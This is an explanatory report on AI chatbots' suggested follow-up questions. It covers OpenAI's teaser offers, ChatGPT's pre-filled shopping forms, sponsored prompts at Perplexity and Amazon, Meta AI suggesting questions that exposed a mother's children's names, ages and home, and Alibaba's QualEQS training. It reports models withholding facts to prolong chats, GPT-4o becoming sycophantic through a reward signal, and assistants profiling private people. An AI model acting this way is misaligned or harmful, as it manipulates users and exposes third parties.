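OpenAI wants the model to ask relevant questions that help it adapt to the user, "not merely to keep the conversation going". In spoken conversations, OpenAI adds, the model should usually answer a clear, self-contained question without asking a follow-up. In one of OpenAI's examples of a bad answer, the model compares humans with chimpanzees and then asks what the user likes best about chimpanzees.

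But OpenAI's examples allow closing offers when the user may want more. Its model answer about the causes of the First World War ends by offering to go deeper into any of them. The model may also ask whether it can help with anything else after a user says thank you, but asking this after the user says goodbye counts as a violation.

Teasers fit these rules poorly. OpenAI also asks for thorough, informative answers, and an answer about taxes is incomplete if the model saves a relevant deduction for the next message.

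OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that GPT-5.3 Instant complied in 84 percent of 596 test conversations, compared with 72 percent for GPT-4o. They give no separate score for closing offers. The test covers 225 points, with an average of fewer than three conversations each, so it could easily miss a habit that appears only with certain questions. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

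### Three explanations

OpenAI has a commercial incentive to prolong conversations, and many people assumed that it wanted to. PCWorld's writer treated this as common knowledge, reasoning that people who chat more are more likely to renew their subscriptions. TechRadar's editor was "convinced" that the offers were mainly there to keep him talking. The offers did keep both writers chatting, but neither cites a document, an employee or a test result showing that OpenAI chose the wording to prolong conversations.

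PCWorld asked OpenAI about the new wording but had received no answer by publication. The writer also asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which agreed that "if you'd like" is more inviting than a direct question. Their answers aren't evidence of what OpenAI intended, because a chatbot has no record of why its developers made a decision.

OpenAI's published rule against trying to increase time on site is weak evidence too, since it is the company's own account of its intentions. The quick update is equally consistent with OpenAI correcting an accident and with it dropping a deliberate choice after users complained.

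The second explanation is that the offers are a side effect of training. If people rate answers more highly when they end with an offer, a model trained on those ratings will make more offers, and might favour intriguing ones if those get the highest ratings. This could happen even if the company didn't want longer conversations. Training on clicks can similarly favour suggestions that arouse curiosity.

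OpenAI has had such an accident before. In April 2025, it announced it had made GPT-4o "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations, then withdrew its latest update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI said that a new reward signal, a score the model learns to raise, had weakened others that had limited this tendency. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that breaks its rules, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

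None of this shows that ratings caused the teasers. Several models made plain offers when tested without a system prompt, which shows that they learned to make offers in training, but not whether they learned it from users' ratings or from examples that OpenAI's staff wrote on purpose. A badly worded system prompt could also have turned plain offers into teasers, as the blog post suggests.

The third explanation is that the offers were an honest attempt to help. OpenAI's rules include closing offers in their examples of good answers, and a short answer with an offer of more can suit people better than a long one. Someone facing heart valve surgery might well want to know the survival rates. PCWorld's writer did not object to relevant follow-up questions.

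This explains the offers of extra work but not the withheld facts. Naming the tax deduction would have helped the user more than announcing that it existed, and would have taken no more space. Still, an attempt to sound helpful or interesting could have produced the teasers by accident.

The evidence suggests that the models learned in training to make plain offers, which OpenAI openly approves of. The teasers probably came from a change to ChatGPT in early 2026, perhaps to its system prompt, but no source establishes why OpenAI made that change. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing what it changed on 16 March and which measurements it used to choose the earlier wording.

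### Shopping forms that arrive filled in

By October 2026, ChatGPT was also asking shoppers questions through a short form with ready-made options for details such as budget and intended use. It turned the selected options into a more detailed prompt. In *The Form Before the Answer*, Ptacek (2026) found these forms in 79.4 percent of 7,313 answers to 765 buying prompts from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

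Ptacek runs Rankscale, which sells brands a tool that tracks how they appear in AI answers and records these forms. He calls the study neutral because no brand sponsored it, but Rankscale benefits if brands believe that the forms decide which products ChatGPT recommends. Counting forms doesn't establish that. The counts are more credible, though they depend on which prompts the company chose. Forms appeared in 94 percent of answers about AI data governance tools, which few people shop for, and in only 7 of 86 answers about travel visas.

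The title and introduction suggest that the questions come before any recommendation, but Ptacek defines the form as appearing under an answer. Some users may therefore have seen products before they reached the form.

Ptacek quotes OpenAI's description of a feature called shopping research, which asks "clarifying questions about things like your budget, who the item is for". He calls this a similar step, so it may not be the same feature. The quoted line also includes nothing about ChatGPT answering the questions itself.

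Yet that is what usually happened. In 86.5 percent of the forms, ChatGPT had already selected an answer to every question. Forms contained an average of 4.4 questions, and 87.1 percent of them asked about budget. In about nine out of ten budget questions, ChatGPT had selected the middle price band. It had other standard guesses too:

- American forms for running shoes assumed a budget of $100 to $150 in 24 of 27 cases.
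- German forms for running shoes assumed a beginner in 25 of 28.
- Forms for video games assumed a PlayStation 5 in 80 of 85.

The chatbot receives a suggested question only if the user clicks it. With a pre-filled form, however, pressing the button underneath, labelled "Find my best options" or similar, submits every answer the user hasn't changed. A runner with no budget in mind could send ChatGPT a request for shoes costing between $100 and $150, and might never learn about a suitable pair for $80.

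The form also makes claims about the user, whereas most suggested questions propose a subject. If the form names the wrong games console, users will probably notice. They are less likely to question a middle price band, because it seems reasonable even if they haven't thought about the price.

There is still a good argument for filling in the form. A chatbot that recommends shoes without asking about the budget has to assume one, and the user can't see or correct that assumption. The form shows the guess on the screen, where the user can change it with one click. Whether this helps depends on how many people read the form before they press the button. Ptacek's count doesn't measure this, because his company collected the answers automatically, without real shoppers.

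A pre-filled form might also make shoppers check the recommendations less carefully. Clarifying questions had that effect in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, even though people had to choose their own replies. To find out, researchers could give half the shoppers the usual form and the other half the same form with nothing selected, then compare the budgets they submit with what they had planned to spend.

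## Perplexity: follow-up questions paid for by advertisers

A company can also make money directly from suggestions by selling the space where they appear. Perplexity began testing this in the United States in November 2024. A brand paid for a follow-up question, which Perplexity labelled "sponsored", and Perplexity's model answered the question if the user clicked it.

The advertisements grew out of the related questions that Perplexity already listed with its answers. Its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, explained the plan in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024), an interview published six months before the launch. Someone researching handbags might see a question, suggested by Chanel, about why the brand has such enduring appeal. The answer would be the same as if the user had thought of the question.

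### The public rules and the sales pitch

Goodwin's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions* lists the first participants as the job site Indeed, the grocery chain Whole Foods Market and the advertising agencies Universal McCann and PMG. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives an early example, "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?"

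Perplexity promised in its announcement that its own technology would answer the sponsored questions. MediaPost's *Perplexity Begins Testing AI Engine Sponsored Ads With Major Brands* adds that brands would not write or edit the answers, and that Perplexity had no plans to give them users' personal information. Brands paid per thousand views of a question, whether or not anyone clicked it. Perplexity said it needed the money to pay the publishers whose pages it used, because subscriptions alone didn't bring in enough.

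Before the launch, Perplexity had offered advertisers more control. It said in its sales presentation that answers to sponsored questions were "approved ahead of time, and can be locked", so that a brand could be comfortable with how it came across. Pixel Envy's *Perplexity Is Pitching Companies on Advertising Opportunities* quotes a Financial Times report from the time that also said the advertiser would approve the answer.

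The presentation doesn't strictly contradict the public rules, because approving an answer isn't the same as writing or editing it. But a brand that can reject an answer has some influence over it, and a locked answer can't change when new information appears. It isn't clear whether Perplexity dropped the approval step before the launch or just left it out of the announcement.

### What "40 percent of users" can mean

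Perplexity's vice president of business development, Ryan Foutty, told Business Insider in 2025 that 40 percent of users click on related questions. The Keyword's *Perplexity tests ‘sponsored follow-up question’ ads* repeats the figure without giving a time period. The figure isn't directly comparable to click-through rates, most of which are far lower, because it is a share of users rather than of displays.

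The share of users who click a related question can be much higher than the click-through rate per displayed set. According to the sales presentation, someone who uses Perplexity on a given day asks an average of 7.5 questions that day, so a hundred such people would see about 750 answers. If 40 of those people each clicked one related question, 40 percent of users would have clicked, but the click-through rate per displayed set would be 5.3 percent.

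If Foutty's figure covers a month in which each person used Perplexity on ten days, the same 40 clicks would be spread over 7,500 answers, and the rate would be about 0.5 percent. The rate would be higher if the people who clicked did so repeatedly. The 40 percent figure could be true at any of these rates.

Shevelenko had used the same number for something else in 2024, when he said that 40 percent of questions had a follow-up. In the sales presentation, follow-ups made up 46 percent of American queries. These two figures probably measure the same thing, since in a simple chain each follow-up comes after exactly one earlier question. Neither figure separates clicked suggestions from typed questions.

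None of the three figures is specific to sponsored questions. Perplexity promised to tell advertisers how many clicks their questions received, so it could have calculated a click-through rate, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

### Does a sponsored question help the user?

Foutty argued that the advertisements helped users "figure out the next question they need to ask" without forcing anything on them. This is the usual argument for follow-up suggestions, and it can apply to sponsored ones. A person looking for work may not know what Indeed offers besides job listings, and could learn something useful from the sponsored question about it.

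Perplexity already had a system that chose related questions without payment. The sponsor's money therefore helped the user only if the sponsored question was better than the one the system would have chosen. That can happen, because these systems make mistakes, but Perplexity published no comparison of sponsored and unsponsored questions.

*A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity’s Nascent But Growing Ads Business*, published by AdExchanger, reports that in spring 2025 a search for the best ice cream led to the sponsored question "Does Whole Foods Market carry freshly made desserts, cookies, and sweets?" Perplexity's head of advertising, Taz Patel, said relevance was the most important factor in choosing an ad. Yet this question shifted the topic from comparing ice creams to one store's desserts.

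Perplexity sometimes reserved the first place in the list for a sponsor, where, as ByteDance found, a suggestion gets extra clicks.

### An honest answer to a question someone paid for

Perplexity's main defence was that advertisers had no influence on its answers. The objection is that a sponsor can still influence what people learn by paying to steer them toward one question rather than another.

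An invented example shows how this could work. Someone tells a chatbot that their back hurts after a day at their desk. The chatbot recommends regular breaks, a higher screen, some exercises and perhaps a better chair. The next question could be either of these:

- **Neutral:** "Which of these changes helps most with back pain?"
- **Sponsored:** "Which Corvane chair is best for back pain?" (Corvane is an invented manufacturer.)

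An honest answer to the sponsored question would compare Corvane's chairs and might criticise some of them. It could be entirely accurate and still leave out other manufacturers' chairs and the free changes. The sponsored question also presupposes that the user should buy a chair. An answer to the neutral question would cover the free changes but would probably leave out models and prices, so someone who had already decided to buy a chair would have to ask again.

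The model could undo some of the damage by adding that other companies make similar chairs, or that the user may not need a new one. But it would have to go beyond the question, and models often provide the requested information even when they detect a problem with the question, as GPT-5 did with many of the patients' questions from Reddit.

The objection still applies if the sponsor doesn't write the question. The Whole Foods question was about Whole Foods because the company was paying, whoever wrote it. Shevelenko spoke of brands suggesting questions, while The Keyword reports that Perplexity's system generated them and advertisers supplied no wording.

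The objection has some good replies. The label told users that someone had paid, and they could ignore the question or type their own. Unpaid suggestions aren't neutral either, since a company decides what its model should favour. OPPO, for instance, gave extra weight to suggestions that operate the phone. Charging advertisers by views also gave Perplexity less reason to write teasers, because it earned the same whether or not people clicked.

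Because Perplexity charged by views, brands paid for people to see the question, whether or not they clicked it. Perplexity told MediaPost that it wanted to encourage users "to express their curiosity about a brand". Users can't tell from a label which question the sponsored one replaced. Perplexity also offered its first partners exclusive rights to a category until the end of 2024. Under such a deal, a rival chair manufacturer couldn't have bought a competing question.

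Sponsored questions could do more harm in medicine. Perplexity's presentation listed health and pharmaceuticals among the launch categories. A sponsored question about one drug could lead to an accurate answer that never mentions a cheaper alternative.

The objection shows that influence is possible but doesn't show that it is large. To measure it, researchers could show half the users a sponsored question and the other half the question the system would otherwise have chosen, then ask everyone which products they considered.

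### Why Perplexity stopped

The test stayed small. Perplexity had fewer than a dozen advertisers in spring 2025, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity advertising head departs nine months after appointment*, which also reports that Patel left on 29 August after nine months. A spokesperson then told Digiday that nothing had changed and the experiments were continuing as planned.

In October, Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers while it worked out how advertising should fit into its product. Existing advertisements were still running then, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers*. The Media Leader's *Will AI companies embrace ad models?* reports that they were gone by the end of the year.

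Executives explained the decision to the Financial Times in February 2026. One said that a user "needs to believe this is the best possible answer", and that with advertisements "a user would just start doubting everything", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models*.

This is plausible. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos survey in which 63 percent of American adults said advertisements in AI search results make them trust the results less. But the survey was about advertisements in general, and what people say about trust may not match what they do. Perplexity released no evidence that users who saw sponsored questions trusted its answers less or stopped using it. The risk to trust was also obvious in 2024, when the company thought labels and independent answers were enough protection.

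The commercial explanation has more evidence behind it. Subscriptions were the core of Perplexity's business, and in Digiday's *When it comes to Perplexity’s ad business*, the spokesperson put advertising at less than 0.01 percent of revenue. Perplexity's annualised revenue was about $200 million by February 2026, according to Goodwin's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*. At 0.01 percent of that, advertising would bring in $20,000 a year.

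Perplexity had said it sold advertisements to pay publishers, but it had also found another way to pay them. In August 2025, it announced that participating publishers would get 80 percent of the revenue from Comet Plus, a subscription connected with its web browser.

The tiny advertising revenue doesn't prove that sponsored questions couldn't sell, however, because Perplexity turned away or neglected advertisers that were willing to pay. The spokesperson said that the company had accepted fewer than 0.5 percent of the advertisers who asked, and described this as deliberate caution. But people at advertising agencies told Digiday that they had trouble getting a meeting or even a reply.

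The two explanations also overlap. In full, the executive said that users must believe in the answer "to keep using the product and be willing to pay for it". A company that depends on subscriptions loses revenue when users stop trusting it. Perplexity probably stopped selling ads because they earned almost nothing and could have put its main income at risk. A company with many more free users and a large advertising business might choose to sell them despite the same concerns about trust.

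### Amazon charges for each click

Amazon now sells suggested questions on a much larger scale. It began testing sponsored prompts in November 2025 and made them generally available in the United States on 25 March 2026, according to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). The prompts appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking one may open a conversation with Amazon's shopping assistant, then called Rufus, or show an answer on the same page. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* that the assistant is now called Alexa for Shopping.

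*Amazon reveals pricing and measurement details for sponsored ads inside Rufus* (Drecksler, 2026) gives the example "Why choose [brand] shirt?" from a leaked sales presentation. The question assumes there are good reasons to choose the shirt, so a direct answer will list its advantages. A shopper who wanted to know about its faults, or about a better shirt from another brand, would have to ask separately.

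Amazon's system differs from Perplexity's in three ways that matter here:

- **Payment:** Amazon charges the advertiser for each click. It therefore has a direct financial reason to prefer wording that attracts clicks, which Perplexity's charge per view didn't provide.
- **Material:** Amazon's prompts draw on the seller's product pages and brand store, among other data. The answer to the ice cream searcher's sponsored question on Perplexity came from Reddit, where Whole Foods didn't control what people wrote.
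- **Choice:** Amazon enrols existing advertising campaigns automatically and uses the targeting that the seller has already set. Its advertising console lists a prompt only after someone has clicked it, so a seller may first see a question there after paying for it. The seller can then pause it.

Amazon's prompts are easier to defend than Perplexity's because of where they appear. People on a product page expect to be sold something, and they often need details that the page doesn't make obvious. Someone who asks Perplexity about back pain may not be shopping at all. This defence weakened in June 2026, when Amazon started placing conversational prompts in display ads on other websites (MediaPost, *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web*, 2026).

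Amazon gives advertisers figures for each prompt's views, clicks, cost and resulting orders. Sellers can see from these figures whether a question is followed by sales, but not whether the shopper would have found something better by asking a different one.

The advertising formats that Google and OpenAI have announced do not include sponsored follow-up questions. In AI Mode, Google places advertisements in its response to the user's own question or in a list of recommendations. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT as labelled links beneath the answer, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks*. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing conversations with a business's own chatbot that start after the user clicks an advertisement, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

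## Meta AI in September 2026: suggested questions about a user's children

A suggested question can harm people who aren't using the chatbot if it invites others to look into their lives. In early September 2026, a mother in Utah found that Meta's assistant was suggesting questions about her young daughter.

Meta AI is part of Facebook and Instagram. It answers what people type and also displays suggested questions under posts. Clicking one starts a conversation with more suggestions, though a question under a post isn't strictly a follow-up, because no conversation has begun.

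### One video and a series of questions

Kalie Robins posted a video on Instagram of herself and one of her two daughters singing in the car. The girl's face was visible, but Robins hadn't said her name. Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that Robins said none of her earlier posts on the account had made her children's names public either. The video also appeared on Facebook, where Robins saw the suggested question "Who's the child passenger?" underneath it.

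She clicked it to see what would happen. The answer named the girl in the car and her sister, who wasn't in the video. Meta AI had apparently combined Robins's Facebook page with posts going back years, many of them by grandparents and other relatives.

A later suggestion was about the daughters' ages, and the assistant answered with a timeline drawn from birthday posts and birth announcements. Robins said another was "Where does Kalie Robins live?" According to her account in Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), the assistant connected old posts about places she had lived with newer information about her current home, although the video had no location attached.

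Robins described all this in a second video. She had a few hundred followers at the time, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026), but the video had more than 5.6 million views within days.

### What the screenshots confirm

Robins also shared screenshots of the questions about the passenger and about ages. They include an answer that refers to a Facebook post by the girls' grandmother showing one of the girls as a newborn. The central part of the story therefore doesn't depend on Robins's memory.

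The evidence about her location is weaker. In her video, Robins said the assistant displayed words about "pinpointing" where she was. That sounds like a progress message, which would appear during a search whether or not the search succeeded. Tech Times UK doesn't report whether the answer gave a street address or only a town. It does mention her claim that the assistant brought up details that could lead someone to her daughters' school, which Yahoo Tech had reported without publishing the details.

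Robins also said that the assistant had shown her a photo she deleted years ago. She was sure it hadn't been on her page since, but admitted that she didn't know how the technology worked. If she is right, a relative may have posted a copy elsewhere, or Meta might have kept the picture. She might also have misremembered deleting it.

*Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, presents the deleted photos as fact. But an AI wrote the entry from news reports, so it adds no evidence, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

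### Meta's reply

Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and that the company had fixed the problem. A spokesperson told Yahoo Tech that Robins should not have received the prompts. The spokesperson said Meta had designed the feature to help people learn more about posts, and that its answers used information the user could already access.

In the statements that Tech Times UK and Marketplace report, Meta doesn't explain what it changed. It might have blocked suggestions about children, removed suggestions from family videos or limited what the assistant can look up. Meta admitted a fault only in the suggestions. If it changed only those, someone who typed "Where does Kalie Robins live?" might still get an answer.

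It's also unclear whether strangers saw the same questions, because Robins was looking at her own post. If Meta's description is right, the answers depend on who is asking, so a grandmother's post visible only to family might have contributed to Robins's answer but not to a stranger's. If the relatives' posts were public, anyone could have received much the same information. Robins assumed that other people could get it, saying the assistant had pieced her information together "to show people where I live".

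A mother doesn't need to ask who is in her back seat or where she lives, so the system probably wrote the questions for anyone who came across the video, or without taking account of who was looking at it. That makes it more likely that other people saw the questions too, though only a test from another account or Meta's own records could have confirmed it.

### Earlier suggestions from Meta AI

By September 2026, Meta had been putting suggestions under posts for more than two years. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described Meta AI offering more information about the subjects of posts in Facebook feeds, which users could not turn off.

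Many of the early suggestions were merely odd. The Falls Church Independent's *Adventures with Meta AI for Facebook*, an undated review written before everyone had the feature, describes a post about the pleasures of coffee and time alone that came with a suggestion to learn more about school. A joke from the sitcom *Seinfeld* led to a suggestion about car battery sizes, and drag racing came up repeatedly. When the reviewer accepted a suggestion to see photos of the Rolling Stones guitarist Keith Richards, the assistant at first couldn't produce any, the same fault as with Bing's question about its feelings. The reviewer chose the silliest examples, so the review doesn't show how often the suggestions were this bad.

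Those suggestions failed because they had little to do with the post, whereas "Who's the child passenger?" was about someone visible in the video. More relevant suggestions are normally better, but a system that can recognise more of what is in a post can also write more intrusive questions about it.

Meta has also tested suggestions in the separate Meta AI app, as cards with headlines. When a user tapped a card, the app generated a whole article. Hart writes in *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed*, an article for The Verge, that the app offered him stories about tea and queuing, apparently because he lives in London. It offered a colleague "My fake Rolex experiment", a first-person story that seemed entirely made up.

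Hart found in his chat history that tapping a card sent the model hidden text along with the headline. The text identified the message as a response to a card and included background information. When he typed the same headline into a separate chat, he got a completely different response. A Meta spokesperson first said that the feed was supposed to suggest relevant things "before you even have to ask". Later that day, the spokesperson called it a limited test that Meta would end.

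Some suggestions may come from other users' prompts. According to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*, people who publicly shared a conversation from the Meta AI app saw a warning that Meta might suggest their prompts in its other apps. One person's question, including any private details in it, could therefore be suggested to someone else. There is no sign that this happened to Robins.

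### The case for questions about posts

People often want context for what they see. They may want to know what happened before a news story or where a travel photo was taken, and a button saves them a search. Under Robins's video, "What song are they singing?" would have been harmless and perhaps welcome.

Meta can also argue that the assistant revealed no secrets. If it used only what the viewer could already see, a patient person could have found the same facts in the family's posts. Robins accepted part of this argument. When people pointed out that she had chosen to put her children online, she replied, "You're right. I did." The episode also usefully showed her how much others could find out, and she now plans to remove identifiable pictures of her daughters and ask relatives and friends to do the same.

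But these facts used to take effort to find, which gave the family some protection. Few people who watch a stranger's video would think of reading her relatives' old posts, and fewer would spend an evening doing it. Meta AI read the posts in seconds, and its suggested question could prompt a viewer who had noticed only the singing to wonder who the child was.

Meta also argues as if permission to see each post were permission to combine them. The grandmother who shared a newborn photo to announce a birth didn't mean to contribute to a profile that would give the child's name and age to someone watching a car video years later. Robins couldn't have prevented this just by being careful with her own posts, and her daughters had no say in it.

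### Why ordinary checks would have passed these questions

None of the questions contained a false assumption. There was a child in the car, the daughters have ages and Robins lives somewhere. Meta AI could answer at least the first two questions. They would therefore have passed checks for truth and answerability, and a system that tested each question in advance would have counted the correct names as a success. The questions were also short, polite and relevant, which is most of what Microsoft's instructions for Bing required.

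Training on clicks could have made the problem worse. Robins clicked because she was alarmed and wanted to know how much the assistant would reveal, but a model trained on her clicks would learn to write more questions like the ones she clicked.

The questions were also more dangerous together than separately. The first answer named a previously unnamed child and mentioned her sister. The second added their ages. If the answer about Robins's home was as precise as she feared, a stranger who followed the same suggestions would have learned both girls' names, their ages, and where to find them. Checking each question separately could miss this risk.

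To catch such questions, a company needs a separate check of whether the assistant should offer them. A simple version would reject any suggestion that asks for the identity, age, home or school of a private person or any child. It would have stopped all three questions quoted here.

The check would need more than the text of the question. The first question contains the word "child", but if the model had written "Who's the passenger?", the check would have needed the video too. "Where does Kalie Robins live?" has the same form as a question about a celebrity, so the check would also need a way to identify private people, which can be difficult. The OECD entry describes Robins as a content creator, which might suggest a public figure, but she had only a few hundred followers. The check would also need the earlier answers, because a question about someone's favourite park becomes more sensitive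 once the conversation has revealed a child's name and neighbourhood.

Such a strict rule would block some harmless suggestions. An aunt might find a suggested question about her nieces' current ages useful, for example. But she could still type the question herself, so wrongly rejecting the suggestion does little harm, as with suggestions about medicines.

It's harder to decide how the assistant should respond when someone types an intrusive question themselves. Refusing every question about a relative's birthday would make it less useful, but answering all of them would let strangers get answers to questions the buttons no longer suggest. A company therefore needs separate rules for what its assistant may suggest and what it may answer.

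### Muse and the people its users know

Marketplace calls the assistant in Robins's case Muse, apparently by mistake. Muse is a newer Meta product, a personal assistant that can read a user's email and carry out tasks such as ordering groceries. It launched on 8 September, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026). Dupré's dates suggest that Robins had already posted her video by then.

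TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) concerns a different product but raises a similar problem. The magazine read Muse's internal instructions, which users can open, and found that Muse updates its notes on each user every hour. It also keeps notes on people who come up in the user's chats, messages and emails, even if they don't use Muse. These notes cover how the people met, what they have in common and what they have argued about.

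Muse also infers goals that the user hasn't mentioned and records which prompts work best on that user. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. With notes like these, an assistant could suggest a personal question without searching through years of posts, and choose the time and wording most likely to get a response. TIME doesn't report that Muse has suggested questions like the ones Robins saw.

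Meta didn't dispute the findings. It said that Muse remembers information about others "that you choose to share" and that users can tell it to forget things. The people in the notes don't get that choice, just as Robins's daughters had no say when their relatives posted about them.

On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) lists his requests, including documents about any profile created "for every person in the user's life" and about minors' use of Muse. He is also looking into reports that Muse may have shown people other users' bank balances. Meta has 30 days to respond. As MadRobot describes it, the investigation covers Muse, not the questions that Meta AI suggests under Facebook posts.

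## Alibaba's shopping assistant: scoring suggestions before trusting them

Instead of relying on clicks, a company can write down what makes a suggestion good and have a second model apply those standards. Sun and colleagues did this for Alibaba's shopping assistant. They first published the system in March 2026 and have called it both QualEQS and Cold-EQS (EQS stands for e-commerce query suggestion).

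They objected to training on clicks alone for two reasons. A new assistant has few clicks to learn from, whereas Baidu's click predictor needed more than 20 million records. People also click on suggestions the assistant can't deliver on. For example, a suggestion about a one-dollar iPhone may attract clicks.

A large shop can't realistically check every suggestion by hand. *Bridging the Gap Between Information Seeking and Product Search Systems* (2024) had already pointed out that products and searches combine in too many ways. It proposed combining human ratings, a judging model and engagement data, first to enforce minimum requirements and then to measure how useful the suggestions are. Alibaba's criteria are mostly minimum requirements.

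### What counts as a bad suggestion

The scoring model applies three criteria to each suggestion:

- **Answerability:** a real customer would ask the question in the shopping app, and it falls within the assistant's subject. "What color of flowers does your girlfriend like?" fails because it asks about someone's private life. Questions about medical advice or the weather also fail.
- **Factuality:** the question contains nothing clearly fictional or impossible. "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP?" fails because one Philippine peso is worth about two US cents.
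- **Information gain:** the question adds something to what the user has said. If the user wants to buy a router, "Can you recommend a router?" fails.

Because this version of answerability bans private matters, it rules out more questions than the usual one. It might have stopped Meta AI's question about where Kalie Robins lives.

The criterion is also weak because the assistant never tries to answer the question. The scoring model only judges whether a shopping assistant ought to handle it. One approved question is whether a headset has noise cancellation, which the assistant can answer only if the seller has supplied the information. Spaeh and colleagues avoided this problem at Celonis by running the assistant and recording what happened.

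The factuality rule is better at catching absurdities than plausible errors. "Why did the maker recall this kettle?" sounds reasonable even if there was no recall, and a scoring model without information on the kettle's history could easily pass it.

Scoring suggestions by information gain can favor invented details. "Are there cheaper phones?" fails as too vague, while a question that includes a 2,500-peso limit the shopper never mentioned can pass.

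### From scores to training

The first round of training still uses clicks. Alibaba ran a commercial model, Qwen-Flash, on 5 percent of its traffic, then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the sets of suggestions that had received a click.

The second round uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A larger model, Qwen-30B-A3B, scores each suggestion:

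r = r_ans · r_fact · r_info

The three factors are the scores for answerability, factuality and information gain. The reward for a set is the average r of its suggestions, multiplied by a score for correct formatting.

Suppose a shopper writes "I want to buy a router" and the model produces these invented suggestions, correctly formatted:

| Suggestion | r_ans | r_fact | r_info | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
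| "Which routers support Wi-Fi 6?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Do you sell a router that needs no power?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Which router is best for a three-bedroom flat?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The set earns (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The second suggestion meets two of the three criteria but scores 0 because Alibaba multiplies the scores for each criterion. If Alibaba averaged them instead, that suggestion would score 2/3 and the set would earn 8/9, so the model would lose little by inviting people to ask for impossible products. The drawback of multiplying is that a suggestion with one fault scores no better than one with three, so the model gets no credit for fixing only some of the faults.

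The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several sets of suggestions for the same conversation and compares each set's reward with the average. If four sets earn 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the average is 2/3. Training makes the first set more likely and the last less likely, and gives the other two no push.

The reward applies to the whole set of suggestions, so training can reinforce a bad suggestion that appears with good ones. If the sets in a group average 1/3, a set that earns 2/3 becomes more likely, including its one faulty suggestion. The reward also doesn't measure variety. Three nearly identical questions could each score 1 if each added something to the shopper's message, although the model's instructions ask for different options.

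As in Alibaba's general assistant, the scores are used only during training, not to check each suggestion before it is shown, so a question about a one-peso iPhone could still appear. In their ethics section, Sun and colleagues write that they exclude sensitive topics both during training and when the model is in use. That implies they filter suggestions before showing them, but they don't describe the filter and mention it only for inappropriate or harmful suggestions.

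### Choosing conversations for further training

Training only on conversations with clicks would teach the model little about the others. Sun and colleagues therefore added conversations in which nobody had clicked, and used the variance of the scores to choose them. For the router example, the variance is:

[(1 − 2/3)² + (0 − 2/3)² + (1 − 2/3)²]/3 = (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9

They call this a measure of uncertainty and describe the chosen conversations as hard or ambiguous. But if every suggestion scores either 0 or 1, the variance of a set of three is 2/9 when the set mixes good and bad suggestions, and 0 when all three are good or all three are bad. The method therefore passes over conversations in which the model fails completely, along with those in which it does everything right.

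A practical argument for leaving out complete failures is that GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses. As *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) explains, a group in which every response gets the same reward provides no learning signal. A model that fails at a conversation every time would produce such groups. However, leaving these conversations out may give the model little practice where it most needs to improve.

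Sun and colleagues repeated the selection and training until the results levelled off after three rounds.

### The test on 500 queries

The final test used 500 shoppers' messages, including requests for recommendations, questions about products, questions about the platform and small talk. Qwen3-Max, another Alibaba model, judged the suggestions. A message counted as a success only if every suggestion met all three criteria. Because the assistant has to respond quickly, the comparison covered only small models and the fast versions of commercial ones.

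| Model | Released | Messages with only good suggestions | Good suggestions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 55.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 56.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Flash | July 2025 | 75.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | April 2025 | 36.7% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on clicked sets | – | 50.5% | 68.8% |
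| The same, plus reinforcement learning | – | 76.9% | 85.4% |
| QualEQS | – | 86.1% | 90.6% |

The commercial models all have successors now, so the table doesn't show what current ones can do. It may also underrate the versions tested. The writing instructions that Sun and colleagues printed don't mention impossible products, medical advice or the weather. If the commercial models worked from those instructions, the judge marked them on rules they hadn't been given, while QualEQS had learned the rules through training. Adding the rules to the other models' instructions would have made the comparison fairer.

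Oddly, only 77 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's suggestions passed on factuality, compared with 95.5 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller and generally much weaker model. The judge may have wrongly classed recent products as fictional, or Gemini may have written more specific questions, which are more likely to contain errors. Sun and colleagues don't explain the result. It is a reason not to read the factuality scores as a general measure of accuracy.

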